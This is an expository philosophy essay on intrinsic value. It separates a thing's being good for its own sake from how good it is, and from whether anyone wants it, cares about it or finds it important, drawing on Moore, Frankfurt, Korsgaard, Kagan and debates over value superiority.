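# Intrinsic value and how much an agent cares about it

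## Intrinsic value, wanting, caring and importance

Intrinsic value is the value that a thing has for its own sake, not as a means to something else. Plato treated pleasure as good in this way, and later philosophers have added knowledge, friendship, beauty, freedom and other things. Western philosophers have used the concept in ethics since ancient Greece. For most of that time, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), they argued about which things have intrinsic value and assumed the concept itself was clear enough. They have examined it closely only in the last hundred years or so.

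We can say that something has intrinsic value without saying how valuable it is, or that anyone must want it or care about it. Philosophers disagree about how these are connected, and the disagreement is hard to follow because in ordinary talk people treat several questions as one.

An everyday case helps to pull them apart. Ruth has a brother who plays chess. She has watched enough games to see what people find in it, and she says, sincerely, that chess is worth playing for its own sake, quite apart from prizes, company or any good it does the mind. She has no interest in playing it. Five questions arise about her:

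- Is chess good for its own sake?
- How good is it?
- Does Ruth want to play it?
- Does she care about it?
- Is it important to her?

Ruth thinks chess is good for its own sake, and she does not want to play. Neither fact determines how good she thinks chess is, or whether it matters to her in some other way.

### Value and its amount

One way to find out whether a thing has intrinsic value is to keep asking why it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of helping people in need. Someone might say that helping them is good because it satisfies their needs, and that satisfying their needs is good because it pleases them. If asked why their being pleased is good, the person may only be able to answer that it just is. Their being pleased would then have intrinsic value, meaning that its goodness does not come from the goodness of anything else, and helping them and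 satisfying their needs would get their goodness from it.

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of what it leads to. If Ruth's brother wins prize money, his playing has instrumental value, since the money pays his rent. The same games can have intrinsic value too. Ruth claims they would still be worth playing if the prizes stopped.

G. E. Moore, the Cambridge philosopher whose *Principia Ethica* (1903) began the modern discussion, proposed a different test, which is to imagine a thing existing entirely by itself and ask whether its existence would be good. A game of chess cannot exist without players, so applying the test to chess means imagining something like two people absorbed in a good game that is not part of a career and has no consequences. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) explain in *A Distinction in Value* that some writers tie the word "intrinsic" more closely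 to this picture and reserve it for value that depends only on a thing's internal properties. Here it has the broader meaning of value for its own sake.

Being good for its own sake also differs from being good for somebody. Health is good for the person who has it, apart from any further benefit it brings. Yet if that person is a villain, one may well deny that his health is a good thing, and even call it a bad one. Conversely, chess could be a good thing and still do nothing for Ruth, because it would bore her.

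The amount of value is how good a thing is. Relief from an itch and relief from a year of severe pain are both good for their own sake, but relief from the pain is far better. Moore compared amounts of value when he argued against hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only intrinsic good. He pointed out that a hedonist must rank a world containing only pleasure above a world with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love, enjoyment of beauty and moral qualities, a ranking he found absurd. One can agree with him and still hold that pleasure has intrinsic value, since his argument concerns which world has more value in total. Similarly, when Ruth says that chess is worth playing for its own sake, she doesn't say how much value it has. She may regard it as a pleasant trifle on a level with crosswords, or as one of the finer things human beings have invented.

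### Wanting, caring and importance

To desire something, in the broad sense, is to be moved toward it to some degree, whether or not one is committed to that desire. Suppose Ruth is waiting for a late train, sees a chess set on a café table and wants to play. When the train arrives, the desire disappears, and she does not mind that it is gone.

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, whose vocabulary much of this debate has adopted, distinguishes caring about something from wanting it a great deal. In *Gründe der Liebe*, the German edition of *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt (2014) argues that the intensity of a desire lies in its capacity to push other inclinations aside, which may have little to do with how important the object is to the person. Ranking one desire above others does not show that the person cares about its object either. In his example, a man who watches television to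 kill time prefers one programme to the others on offer, but it does not follow that he cares about that programme at all.

For Frankfurt, caring about something means wanting it and being committed to continuing to want it. Ruth's brother cared about the game in this sense. After a winter of bad losses, he was troubled to notice that his desire to play was fading, so he found a new teacher in the hope of getting it back. He wanted to play and wanted that desire to last, whereas Ruth, at the station, had only the desire to play.

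A thing's importance to a person is the difference it makes to something else, and philosophers disagree about what that something is. Frankfurt thinks it is what the person cares about. Quinn, in a review of *The Reasons of Love*, reports Frankfurt's example of background radiation, which is important to many people who don't know it exists. They don't care about radiation, but presumably they care about their health, which radiation affects. Frankfurt's critics measure the difference by what is good for the person, whether or not she cares about it. The two accounts often agree. If the brother's livelihood depends on chess, then chess is important to Ruth on Frankfurt's account, because she cares about her brother. But if learning chess would make Ruth's own life better in a way unconnected to anything she cares about, chess would be important to her on the critics' account but not on Frankfurt's.

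The verb "to value" does little to clarify these distinctions, because philosophers disagree about what valuing is. *Valuing ice cream sandwiches* surveys the main accounts: some philosophers identify valuing a thing with desiring it, some with judging it to be good, and others with a combination of judgement, motivation and emotion. Ruth already values chess if valuing is judging good, but not if it also requires motivation or feeling. "Caring" and "judging good" are therefore safer terms.

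### Four ways in which value and caring might be related

One possibility is that *caring creates value*. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes held that a thing's goodness consists in someone's desire for it, and in the eighteenth, David Hume held that people who call things good project their own sentiments onto them. Neither wrote about caring in Frankfurt's sense, but both explained value in terms of an attitude rather than the reverse. If caring creates value, chess has no merit independent of anyone's interest in it. Ruth's remark can then be true only if she means that chess has value for her brother and others who love it, or that it would come to have value for her if she took it up.

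A milder version of this idea attracts people who reject Hobbes's. Value realists believe that value exists in the world for people to discover and that human attitudes do not create it. Kirwin, in *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy*, says that most realists still allow exceptions. She quotes Thomas Nagel, who thinks that most human pursuits are optional and get their value only from the interest people develop in them. A board game seems to be a good example. Frankfurt (2009), in *The Reasons of Love*, similarly says that he loved his children before they were born, when he knew nothing of their merits, and that the particular value he sees in them depends on his love. But he is describing the value that children have for the parent who loves them. In the same chapter he accepts that people may devote themselves to one project while admitting that another has greater inherent merit, which would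 make no sense if devotion were the only source of merit.

A second, opposing possibility is that *value requires caring in proportion*. Arguments for it usually start from the idea of a fitting attitude, a response such as love, desire or admiration that its object merits. Franz Brentano, C. D. Broad, W. D. Ross and A. C. Ewing all proposed, with various qualifications, that to be intrinsically good is to be such that it is fitting to value the thing for its own sake. If people also ought to have the attitudes that fit, and the strength of an attitude should match the amount of value, then proportionality follows, the claim that one should care about goods in proportion to how good they are. Ruth is then at fault, because she either cares too little about chess or thinks too highly of it. How far she falls short depends on how good chess is. If it is a small good, a faint interest would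 be enough.

It may also be that *value permits caring without requiring it*. In Frankfurt's view, saying that something has intrinsic value suggests that someone could sensibly want it for its own sake, but doesn't imply that anyone does or should. His examples are a life of deep meditation and a life of knightly virtue. A person can recognise the worth of such lives, feel no attraction to either, and find it quite acceptable if nobody pursues them. On this view, Ruth makes no mistake in not playing chess, and she would make none if she changed her mind and spent her evenings playing.

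Finally, value and caring may be *independent*. On this view, as on the permission view, Ruth makes no mistake, so her case alone cannot distinguish the two. Suppose she has a neighbour who has devoted himself for years to counting the district's lamp-posts, and the counting has no worth apart from his devotion to it. If value is what makes caring permissible, his devotion lacks the justification that Ruth's would have if she took up chess. If value and caring are independent, the worthlessness of the counting is no objection to his caring about it, just as the worth of chess is no objection to Ruth's indifference.

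The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two thought experiments that challenge any tight link between value and fitting attitudes. In the first, Krister Bykvist imagines a situation in which there are happy egrets and nobody who welcomes the fact. If the happiness of egrets is good, this situation is presumably good as well. Yet nobody could welcome it, because if someone did, the situation would no longer hold. It therefore seems to be good even though no ordinary favourable response to it can be fitting. A defender of the link can reply that the only attitudes that count are those one can have toward a situation that is neither real nor believed to be real, but this excludes such natural responses to goodness as taking pleasure in it. In the second, an evil demon threatens to make you suffer severely unless you value him for his own sake. You have good reason to do so, although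 he is not good. Many philosophers answer that this is the wrong kind of reason, since it concerns what you gain from the attitude rather than any merit in the demon. Even if both examples succeed, they show only that value and fitting attitudes sometimes do not coincide, which falls well short of showing that they are independent.

The four relations exclude one another only if "value" means the same thing in each. Frankfurt can say both that love makes its object valuable to the lover and that things have inherent merits which leave people free to care about them or not, because value to someone differs from value for its own sake. Two philosophers who disagree about whether caring creates value may have different kinds of value in mind.

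### What people care about and what they should care about

Whether Ruth cares about chess is a fact about her psychology. One could establish that she does not by asking her, watching what she does, and seeing whether she minds when an occasional wish to play fades. But observing Ruth cannot settle whether she should care about chess, because that is a question about which caring is warranted. Proportionality is also a claim about which caring is warranted. A survey which found that most people who admire chess never play it would therefore neither refute proportionality nor confirm the view that value merely permits caring, since those people might care less than they should.

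In *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2005) argues that a desire does not by itself give a person any reason to act. It gives him the problem of whether to accept the desire as his own or shut it out. Someone who accepts a desire and means to keep it has a commitment and not merely a want, but his commitment does not show that the object of the desire deserves his concern. As Quinn observes, a person can on Frankfurt's view be wholehearted in loving horrendously bad things.

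Importance raises the same difficulty. Frankfurt holds that if a person cares about something, it follows that it is important to him. *The Moral. The Personal, and the Importance of What We Care About* (2002) disputes this, granting that caring sometimes generates real importance but arguing that it can also blind a person to what is really important to him, in which case it only strengthens a false belief. For example, a man might be so absorbed in a feud with his neighbours that he doesn't notice his marriage is failing. Frankfurt can reply that the man also cares about his marriage, and that this is why its collapse is important to him. But he can't give that reply if the man has stopped caring about the marriage altogether, and the dispute is then about whether anything can be important to a person without some connection to what he cares about.

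The philosopher Bernard Williams also distinguished what is important to someone from what is simply important. The Stanford Daily's *What matters, and why?* (2019) quotes him as saying that people should find important some of the things that are simply important, along with many that are not, and should be able to tell them apart. His ideal easily accommodates chess players and people like Ruth, but it fits less well someone whose concerns, however deep, include nothing that is important in its own right.

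These distinctions matter to anyone who infers a person's values from her behaviour. A choice shows most directly what moved her on one occasion, and it doesn't settle what she thinks is good, what she cares about or what she ought to care about. To an observer, Ruth's years without playing chess look the same as those of someone who thinks the game is worthless. If she played a single game at the station, she would look like someone who loves it.

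## Whether "intrinsic" names a kind of value or an amount

When Ruth says that chess is worth playing for its own sake, she is saying what its value depends on. She could add how much value it has without contradicting herself. Her listeners may also take her to mean that anything good for its own sake is worth more than anything merely useful. That does not follow from what she said, and a simple comparison shows that it is false.

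### A minute of pleasure and a vaccine

Suppose a man on a bench enjoys the sun on his face for one minute. If pleasure is good for its own sake, that minute has intrinsic value, though very little. The value of a vaccine that will save ten thousand lives is instrumental, since nobody would have any use for it if the disease did not exist. If we could have only one, we should choose the vaccine.

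One might correctly object that we are really comparing the minute with ten thousand lives, which also have intrinsic value, since the vaccine is good only because the lives are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that things that are good only because of something else add no value of their own to the world. If the disease had died out by itself and the same people had lived, the world would be no worse for lacking the vaccine. Adding the vaccine's value to the value of the lives would count the same good twice. In this sense, even the minute on the bench adds value that the vaccine does not.

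But the claim about rank still fails. Someone deciding whether to pay for the vaccine wants to know how much better things will go with it than without it, and they will go enormously better. A means cannot be worth more than all the good it brings about and all the harm it prevents, but it can be worth far more than some unrelated end. Intrinsic value does have priority over instrumental value in explanation, because we explain why the vaccine is good by mentioning the lives it saves, and not the reverse.

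Philosophers disagree about whether a thing can be instrumentally good just by preventing something bad. An aspirin may stop a headache and have no other significant effect. Some would call it instrumentally good, while others call a thing instrumentally good only if its effects include something good in itself. The vaccine qualifies on either view, because the people it saves go on to enjoy many things.

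### Moore's definition

Moore (1922), in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value*, built amounts into the definition of intrinsic value. He asked what people are really arguing about when they dispute whether goodness is "subjective". He considered a theory on which one type of human being is better than another if evolution tends to increase its numbers. This theory makes goodness objective, because it doesn't depend on anyone's feelings. Yet people who insist that goodness is objective would firmly reject it, because the better type would become the worse one under other circumstances or other laws of nature. Moore concluded that, besides objectivity, these people want a kind of value that circumstances cannot change.

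Moore defines a kind of value as intrinsic if whether a thing has it, "and in what degree", depends only on the thing's intrinsic nature. In this narrower use of the word, the same thing cannot have more of the value in one situation than in another, and anything exactly like it must have the same amount.

Moore meant "must" very strictly. Exactly similar things must have the same intrinsic value even in universes with different causal laws, just as a patch of colour exactly like a given yellow patch would be yellow in those universes too. It is not enough that such things never happen to differ in value, or that the laws of nature prevent them from differing. This is why he thought no subjective kind of value could be intrinsic. An exact copy of a painting that somebody loves could exist in a universe without that person, where perhaps nobody would love it.

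Moore also explained how two things of the same quality can differ in intrinsic nature. A very loud sound is not exactly like a very soft one, even if they differ only in loudness. In the same way, a strong pleasure and a faint one differ in intrinsic nature, so they can differ in how much intrinsic value they have. The man's minute in the sun can therefore have value that is wholly intrinsic but very small. The vaccine's value is not intrinsic by Moore's definition, since an identical vial would be worthless in a world without the disease, but that doesn't determine how much good the vaccine does in ours. Similarly, a feather's mass is small even though it depends only on the feather, while its weight depends on which planet it is on.

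Some philosophers doubt that goodness comes in amounts. Saying that one thing is better than another requires only a ranking, like the ranking of arm strength that a series of arm-wrestling matches would produce, while saying that it is twice as good requires a scale with a zero and a unit, like the one we have for length. One could accept the ranking and reject the scale. Others hold that some goods cannot be ranked against each other, even as equals. Isaiah Berlin, the historian of ideas, is often thought to have held this about liberty and equality.

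Moore thought that one cannot always find the value of a whole by adding up the values of its parts. For example, he thought the awareness of a beautiful object had great value, although awareness by itself and the object by itself have little or none. Ross considered two people, one good and one bad, where one is happy and the other unhappy. He thought it better that the good person be the happy one, though the same virtue, vice, happiness and unhappiness would exist either way.

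The moral philosopher T. M. Scanlon objects to the idea that goodness comes in amounts and that we have reason to promote whatever has more of it. Scanlon (2023) explains that he intended his "buck-passing" account as an alternative. On this account, our reasons to value a thing come from features such as its being pleasant or its casting light on a problem, rather than from its goodness itself. Someone who accepts the account can still ask whether the reasons for one option are stronger than those for another, but would no longer expect a single quantity to settle the question.

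These are serious doubts about measuring value, but they do not arise from the word "intrinsic", because they apply to instrumental value too. If nobody can say whether liberty is better than equality, nobody can say whether a law useful only for promoting liberty is better than one useful only for promoting equality.

### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Moore assumed that the value things have as ends is the value that depends only on their internal nature. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard disputed this in an influential 1983 essay, *Two distinctions in goodness* (reprinted as Korsgaard 2012). She distinguishes where a thing's value comes from (the thing itself or something else) from how we value it (as an end or as a means). She therefore contrasts "intrinsic" with "extrinsic", and "instrumental" with "final", meaning valued as an end.

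If these are separate contrasts, something could get its value from elsewhere and still be an end. One of Korsgaard's examples is a mink coat. People who want one would not exchange it for a warmer plastic parka, and they might list it with travel or peace of mind among the things they have always hoped for. Yet we would never have thought of coats if we did not get cold, and the appeal of mink also depends on economic and symbolic circumstances. Kant's view of happiness is similar. Everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it was good only when accompanied by a good will.

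Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, accepts the separation but points out gaps in it. Penicillin was useful for thousands of years before anyone discovered what it could do, so being instrumentally good cannot just be a matter of how people value something. And a man may value his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, rather than for itself or for its effects. Langton therefore applies the whole set of terms both to the value that things have and to the ways people value them. These can differ, as when a miser values money for its own sake even though its value is instrumental.

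The word "source" raises a further difficulty, which Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen illustrate with chess. Whether a move is legal depends on the move and the position on the board, but the position has this effect only because people have agreed on the rules. One could call either the position or the agreement the source of the move's legality. Similarly, human desires might be what makes things valuable, as Korsgaard suggests, even if people desire those things purely for their internal features. The value would then still rest on internal features, just as the move's legality rests on the position. To show that a thing can be valuable for its own sake because of its relations to other things, one needs a case in which people value the thing for the relation itself.

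Korsgaard's thinking has since changed direction. *Natural History of the Good Selections* (Korsgaard 2025) argues that everything good must be good for someone. If so, a thing's goodness can be a fact about that thing alone only if the thing includes someone it benefits.

### Lincoln's pen and Diana's dress

In *Rethinking intrinsic value* (1998), the American moral philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation may be valuable for its own sake because of its history. The pen was once extremely useful and no longer is, but if he is right, its disappearance would still be a loss to the world. An identical pen from the same workshop would have no such value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add the examples of a dress that belonged to Princess Diana, which her admirers treasure because it was hers, and a wilderness that no human being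 has touched. We might value the wilderness for being untouched even if we could never go there.

Some of their examples concern how much value a thing has, as well as whether it has any. If many of Napoleon's hats still exist, each may be worth considerably less for its own sake than if there were only one. A rare stamp might lose value if the Post Office printed a few hundred million more, even though the stamp itself would not have changed. If these judgements are right, neither whether a thing is valuable for its own sake nor how valuable it is depends only on its internal nature, and Moore was wrong on both points.

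The Swedish philosopher Ingmar Persson (2001) observes that an ugly clear-cut in a forest does not seem to become worse for its own sake when loggers clear other areas in the same ugly way, though the total amount of ugliness increases. Rarity thus appears to make good things more valuable without having any clear effect on how bad bad things are. If rarity really affected value, we would want to know why it did so only for good things. A possible explanation is that we are more anxious about losing a good thing when there are few of its kind, and mistake this anxiety for a perception of greater value.

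Followers of Moore usually reply to all these examples by assigning the value to something larger. They say, for example, that the fact that an untouched wilderness exists is valuable for its own sake, rather than the wilderness itself. Being untouched is a relation between the wilderness and human beings, but it is internal to that fact. The fact's value can then depend only on its internal nature, as Moore required. This also makes values simpler to add up, since the things being added are all of one type.

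Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer that the reply gets the order of explanation backwards, because the existence of the wilderness is good only because the wilderness itself is good. They also doubt that one can always find a suitable fact. Someone who treasures Diana's dress may think that people should preserve it without thinking that the world is better for containing it. Perhaps it matters that the dress continues to exist now that it has been made, or only that nobody deliberately destroys it. We also cherish or protect things, whereas we promote or prefer states of affairs. If cherishing is a fitting response to value, as promoting is, there is less reason to insist that only facts can have value.

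Miles Tucker defends Moore with a different argument in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. He begins from the widely shared idea that a thing has value for its own sake only if it does not have that value because something else is valuable. According to Kagan, the pen is valuable because it was useful. But it was useful because it helped to bring about something good, so the pen is valuable because something else is, and not for its own sake. The argument also applies to the dress, since presumably nobody would treasure it if Diana had been a villain. Tucker proposes that the pen and the dress have sentimental value, which is value for particular people because of what they feel. This would explain why the pen is more than a tool without implying that the world is better for containing it.

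This argument depends heavily on the word "because". A defender of Kagan could reply that the pen's usefulness is a condition of its value, and that this value does not merely reflect the value of emancipation. That reply is harder to maintain if we imagine that the pen had signed a trivial document, since its value then seems to vanish. Tucker's argument is therefore strong against the pen example. But he concedes that he has no similar argument against the example of untouched wilderness, whose value does not obviously come from the value of anything else. The wilderness remains the best example of something valuable for its own sake because of a relation.

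*Value Theory* (Hurka 2014) describes two accounts of intrinsic goodness that roughly correspond to the two sides. On the strict account, a state's intrinsic goodness can depend only on its intrinsic properties. On the looser one, it is the share of the world's total goodness located in that state, whatever the goodness depends on, and that share can be tiny. The two accounts can disagree about whether the existence of the pen has intrinsic value, but neither implies that a thing with intrinsic value has a lot of it.

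### Goods that outrank any quantity of others

So far, kind and amount appear to be separate matters, but several philosophers have thought that certain kinds of value determine how a thing ranks against others. John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are of higher quality than others, and that people who know both kinds well would not give up the higher for any quantity of the lower. Ross came to believe that no amount of pleasure could outweigh virtue. Kant wrote that rational beings have a dignity above all price.

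Kant's claim is the least likely to be about amounts. If it meant that rational beings have infinite intrinsic value, our world, which contains such beings, would seem to be the best possible, and Kant rejected that conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia therefore suggests reading him as concerned with how we ought to behave towards rational beings. We may exchange a thing that has a price for its equivalent, but a person has no equivalent. Someone can obey a rule against exchanging people for other goods without any view about how much value a person adds to the world.

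Ross's claim is about amounts, although he put it misleadingly. He said that virtue and pleasure cannot lie on the same scale, because if they did, enough pleasure would outweigh a little virtue. But his claim that any amount of virtue is better than any amount of pleasure already compares the two. He had reason to reject only a scale on which a unit of virtue equals some number of units of pleasure, and he could reject that while still ranking virtue above pleasure.

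Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, in *Value Superiority*, distinguish two relations of this type. One good is *strongly superior* to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Ross thought virtue was superior to pleasure in this way. A good is *weakly superior* to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other. Knutsson, in *Many valued logic sequence arguments value theory*, cites Noah Lemos, who thinks it better for a million people to live excellent lives than for any number of worm-like creatures to each feel a few seconds of pleasure. This commits Lemos to weak superiority, but not to the claim that a single excellent life would be enough.

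Mill, Ross and Lemos all compare intrinsic goods with other intrinsic goods, so even if they are right, it does not follow that intrinsic goods outrank instrumental ones. An instrumental good can outrank an intrinsic one. If any amount of virtue is better than any amount of pleasure, then a school whose only merit is making one pupil slightly more honest is worth more than all the pleasure in the world, although the school is only a means.

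It may seem that a good can outrank every quantity of another only if it is infinitely valuable. That would be true if each unit of the lesser good added the same amount. Suppose the greater good is worth 3 and each unit of the lesser adds 0.01. Then 301 units of the lesser good are worth 3.01, and the greater good loses. But suppose instead that successive units add less and less: the first adds 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/4, and so on. After *n* units the total is

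1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2 − 1/2ⁿ⁻¹

Ten units are worth about 1.998, and the total never reaches 2, however many units we add. A good worth 3 is therefore better than any quantity of the lesser good, though every value is finite. *On Millian Discontinuities* describes such cases as violations of the Archimedean axiom, the principle that enough of any good, however small its value, outweighs any other.

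Moore could accept this example even though, on his definition, exactly similar things have exactly the same intrinsic value. He denied that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, so he could say that the tenth pleasure has the same intrinsic value as the first but contributes less to the whole. Such shrinking contributions are more plausible in some cases than in others. The hundredth identical afternoon on the beach may well add little to a life, but it is harder to believe that one person's relief from pain adds almost nothing to the world because a million strangers have had the same relief.

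### The objection from small steps

A well-known objection to superiority starts with a series of goods running from the greater to the lesser, each only slightly worse than the one before. The series might run, for instance, from Mill's enjoyment of poetry down to the pleasure of scratching an itch. It seems that enough of each pleasure should make up for the slight loss of quality at each step. If so, we can move down the series, gaining value each time, until we reach a quantity of scratching that is better than the poetry. To avoid this conclusion, a believer in superiority must apparently say that somewhere in the series a tiny difference in quality outweighs any difference in quantity.

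The numbers from the previous example show that this is partly right. Suppose there is a middle good between the good worth 3 and the good whose first unit is worth 1. Let its first unit be worth 1.8, and let each further unit of any of the three goods add half as much as the unit before. Three units of the middle good are worth 3.15, which beats one unit of the greater. Four units of the lesser good are worth 1.875, which beats one unit of the middle. But twelve units of the lesser good do not beat one unit of the greater, because any number of lesser units is worth less than 2. The two rates can't be multiplied, since four lesser units outweigh one middle unit but twelve do not outweigh three. So the greater good is strongly superior to the lesser, although it is not strongly superior to the middle good, nor is the middle good strongly superior to the lesser.

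However, the steps do involve weak superiority. Two units of the middle good are worth 2.7, and no quantity of the lesser good can match that. *Millian Superiorities* shows that if there is a superiority between the ends of such a series, none of the steps has to be a case of strong superiority, but at least one must be a case of weak superiority. If none were, enough of each good would outweigh any given quantity of the one before it, so enough of the last good would outweigh any given quantity of the first.

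Weak superiority between neighbours can still be hard to accept. Consider two goods with the same shrinking contributions, where the first unit of one is worth 1.01 and the first unit of the other is worth 1. Seven units of the slightly better good are worth just over 2.004, which no quantity of the slightly worse good can ever equal. Anyone who finds this absurd has a reason to doubt that the value of such goods has a ceiling. One could avoid the conclusion by holding, as some philosophers do, that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. But then it becomes difficult to say how good anything is compared with everything else.

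The objection thus makes superiority harder to accept but doesn't show that it is impossible. In the worked example, superiority still depends on amounts. The greater good is superior because it is worth 3, while any amount of the lesser good is worth less than 2 in total.

### What "kind, not magnitude" can mean

Someone who says that friendship and money differ in kind, not in amount, may mean only that friends are good in themselves while money is good for what it buys. This claim is about whether a thing's value depends on other things, and it leaves open how good any particular friendship is. A lukewarm friendship may be worth less than the money for an operation. Frankfurt also needs only this distinction when he calls a life of meditation intrinsically valuable without ranking it.

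The same words can also mean that no sum of money could make up for the loss of a friend. This claim of superiority doesn't follow from the fact that money is a means, since the money might pay for a vaccine. Supporting it requires comparing friendship with the things money buys. Or the speaker may mean that friends are not for sale, which is a claim about how to treat them. A person could consistently accept that and still think that some of his friendships add very little to his life.

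## Frankfurt's argument that one can value a thing and not care about it

If calling a thing intrinsically valuable leaves open how valuable it is, it also leaves open whether anyone will care about it. Frankfurt draws two conclusions. The modest one is that a person can correctly judge a thing to be valuable and yet not care about it, without making any mistake. The strong one is that a thing is important to someone only because of what that person cares about. Frankfurt presents the two together, but they need different arguments.

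### What caring adds to wanting

Frankfurt (2004), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, imagines someone who, in an idle moment, feels like flicking away a crumb. He wants to flick it and has no objection to doing so, yet he doesn't care about it at all. Frankfurt distinguishes this from giving the crumb a very low priority, because a thing with a low priority still has some place among a person's concerns. The man would be willing to lose all interest in the crumb, and if the telephone rang and he forgot it, he wouldn't feel that he had neglected anything.

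A person who cares about something, like Ruth's brother, is committed to continuing to want it, at least until he gets it, and regards neglecting the desire as a lapse. Caring therefore concerns how a person's desires are connected over time. Someone who cared about nothing could still have one desire after another, but he would play no part in deciding which of them lasted.

Jech (2009), in *Wholehearted Love*, quotes Frankfurt's remark that caring about a thing may be no more than "a certain complex mode of wanting" it. On this account, someone who cares about a thing desires it and has a further desire about that desire, and neither desire has to include a judgement that the thing is good. An ordinary desire leads us to try to get what we want, but Jech finds it less clear what a desire to have a desire leads us to do, since wanting to want something is often not enough to make us want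 it. Frankfurt has at least a partial answer in the case of caring, since we can take steps to maintain a desire, though they may fail.

Frankfurt's definition of caring is harder to apply to people who wish they could stop caring. A man may long to stop caring about the woman who left him. He seems to care about her, even though he does not want his desire to continue. Frankfurt acknowledges that people are often divided in this way, and says that sometimes we can say only that part of a person loves something and part of him does not. He then sets such cases aside and discusses people who love without reservation, whom his definition fits best.

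Frankfurt treats love as a form of caring, less passionate than romance. To love something is to be concerned for its existence and its good, for its own sake, and one cannot start or stop this concern at will. The object may be a person, a country, a tradition or an ideal, and the lover need not like it. He will not accept a substitute, however similar, whereas for someone devoted to helping the sick, any sick person will do. He also takes the interests of what he loves as his own, so he gains when it flourishes and suffers when it is harmed.

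### What does not follow from what

Judging a thing valuable does not commit a person to wanting it. Frankfurt's lives of meditation and knightly virtue were examples of this, and in the 2004 lectures he adds a reason why such cases are so common. Many things we acknowledge to be valuable "do not fit into our lives", he says, and we reasonably ignore them. Other things may be more important to us even if they have less value. A baker may think marine biology a finer pursuit than baking, yet never open a book about it.

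Frankfurt uses "reasonably" to mean that there may be nothing wrong with the baker. This makes his claim stronger than the familiar point that people can fail to want what they think is good because they are, for example, depressed or exhausted. Some philosophers hold that sincerely judging something to be good always brings some motivation. If they are right, the baker must feel at least slight interest when a programme about whales comes on. But slight interest is far from caring, so Frankfurt does not need to settle that dispute.

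Frankfurt also applies the point to morality. Even if it were entirely clear what morality commands, he says, we would still have to decide how much to care about obeying it. This is much more contentious than the claim about the baker. Nobody wrongs anyone by leaving marine biology alone, whereas moral requirements are supposed to bind us whether or not they fit into our lives. Someone could therefore accept the claim for marine biology and reject it for keeping promises. To extend the claim to morality, Frankfurt needs his strong conclusion about the source of importance.

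Wanting a thing for its own sake does not amount to caring about it either. In an example that Quinn reports, Frankfurt says that when he wants an ice cream cone, he wants it simply for the pleasure of eating it, not as a means to some further goal. It doesn't follow that he cares about eating it or that eating it is important to him.

It is hard to see any value in flicking a crumb, but eating ice cream gives pleasure, which is a standard example of an intrinsic good. One can therefore read the ice cream case as depending on the difference between the kind of value a thing has and the amount of it. The pleasure is good for its own sake, but there isn't much good in it, so a sensible person can want it as an end and soon forget about it.

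An ice cream has little value, which helps to explain why it would be odd to be committed to one. But the amount of value people see in things does not fully explain how much they care about them. If it did, everyone who recognised the worth of a life of meditation would feel drawn to it. People also care for years about things they admit are minor. A man may organise his summers around growing the heaviest marrow in the county and readily agree that very little depends on it.

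A person can also care about something without believing that it has any merit of its own. Frankfurt says that we can come to love a thing without noticing its value, and even while recognising that it is thoroughly bad. He calls such love a misfortune, but says that it happens. If his own children turned out to be ferociously wicked, he says, he might regret loving them, but he suspects that he would go on loving them anyway.

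Frankfurt's most general example is the wish to stay alive. Most people treat the fact that an action would save their life as a reason to do it, without first working out how much their life is worth. Bernard Williams thought that our projects give us our reason to go on living. Frankfurt replies that this is true only of people who are seriously depressed. He thinks the rest of us intend to go on living anyway, and look for worthwhile projects because we would prefer not to be bored.

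Frankfurt does think a lover must have one belief about value, that what he loves is valuable *to him*. But it has this value because he loves it, and the belief involves no comparison with the merits of other things. Suppose a man can save only one of two drowning people, a woman he loves or a stranger. If he really loves her, Frankfurt says, her need for help already gives him a stronger reason to save her than to save the stranger. He does not have to think that she is the better person. In Williams's original version of the case, the woman is described only as the man's wife. Frankfurt objects that this leaves out the essential fact, that the man loves her, since a wife might have repeatedly tried to murder her husband.

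Frankfurt holds that parents generally care about the good of their small children purely for its own sake. Quinn suspects that this is common only where parents do not expect to depend on their children in old age. Elsewhere, he thinks, parents would also care about their children for the help they will one day give. If so, Frankfurt has overstated how pure parental love usually is. But Frankfurt's claim about love and value requires only that a parent can love a child without seeing special merit in the child, and a mother who hopes for support in old age can still do that.

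### The argument that nothing is inherently important

Some things are important to people only because they care about them. Frankfurt's example is who will win the American League batting title, which matters to some baseball fans and probably to nobody else. Other things, like background radiation, are important even to people who have never heard of them. Frankfurt concludes that a thing is important to a person only if the person cares about it or it makes a difference to something he cares about.

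Examples alone can't establish that, because someone might think that health is important to people whether or not they care about it. Frankfurt's argument for the general claim runs as follows:

1. If everything would be exactly the same with a thing as without it, the thing is not important.
2. So a thing is important only if it makes a difference.
3. Some differences are trivial, so a thing is important only if it makes an important difference.
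4. We therefore cannot know whether a thing is important until we know how to tell whether the difference it makes is important.
5. The same question then arises about that difference, and so on without end.
6. If judgements of importance have a rational ground at all, the ground must be something other than further judgements that things are inherently important.
7. The only such ground is what people care about.
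8. So nothing is inherently important, and a thing is important to a person only if it makes a difference that he cares about.

The battery in a smoke alarm is important to a father because the alarm won't sound without it. The alarm is important because it would wake the family in a fire, and waking is important because otherwise his daughter might die. If someone asks why her survival is important, Frankfurt would answer that the father loves her. A philosopher who believes in objective value would answer that a child's life is a very great good. Either answer ends the questions without appealing to importance, and the first six steps of the argument give no reason to prefer one to the other. Frankfurt excludes value at the seventh step, which he introduces with the words "The truth is, I believe" and does not separately argue for.

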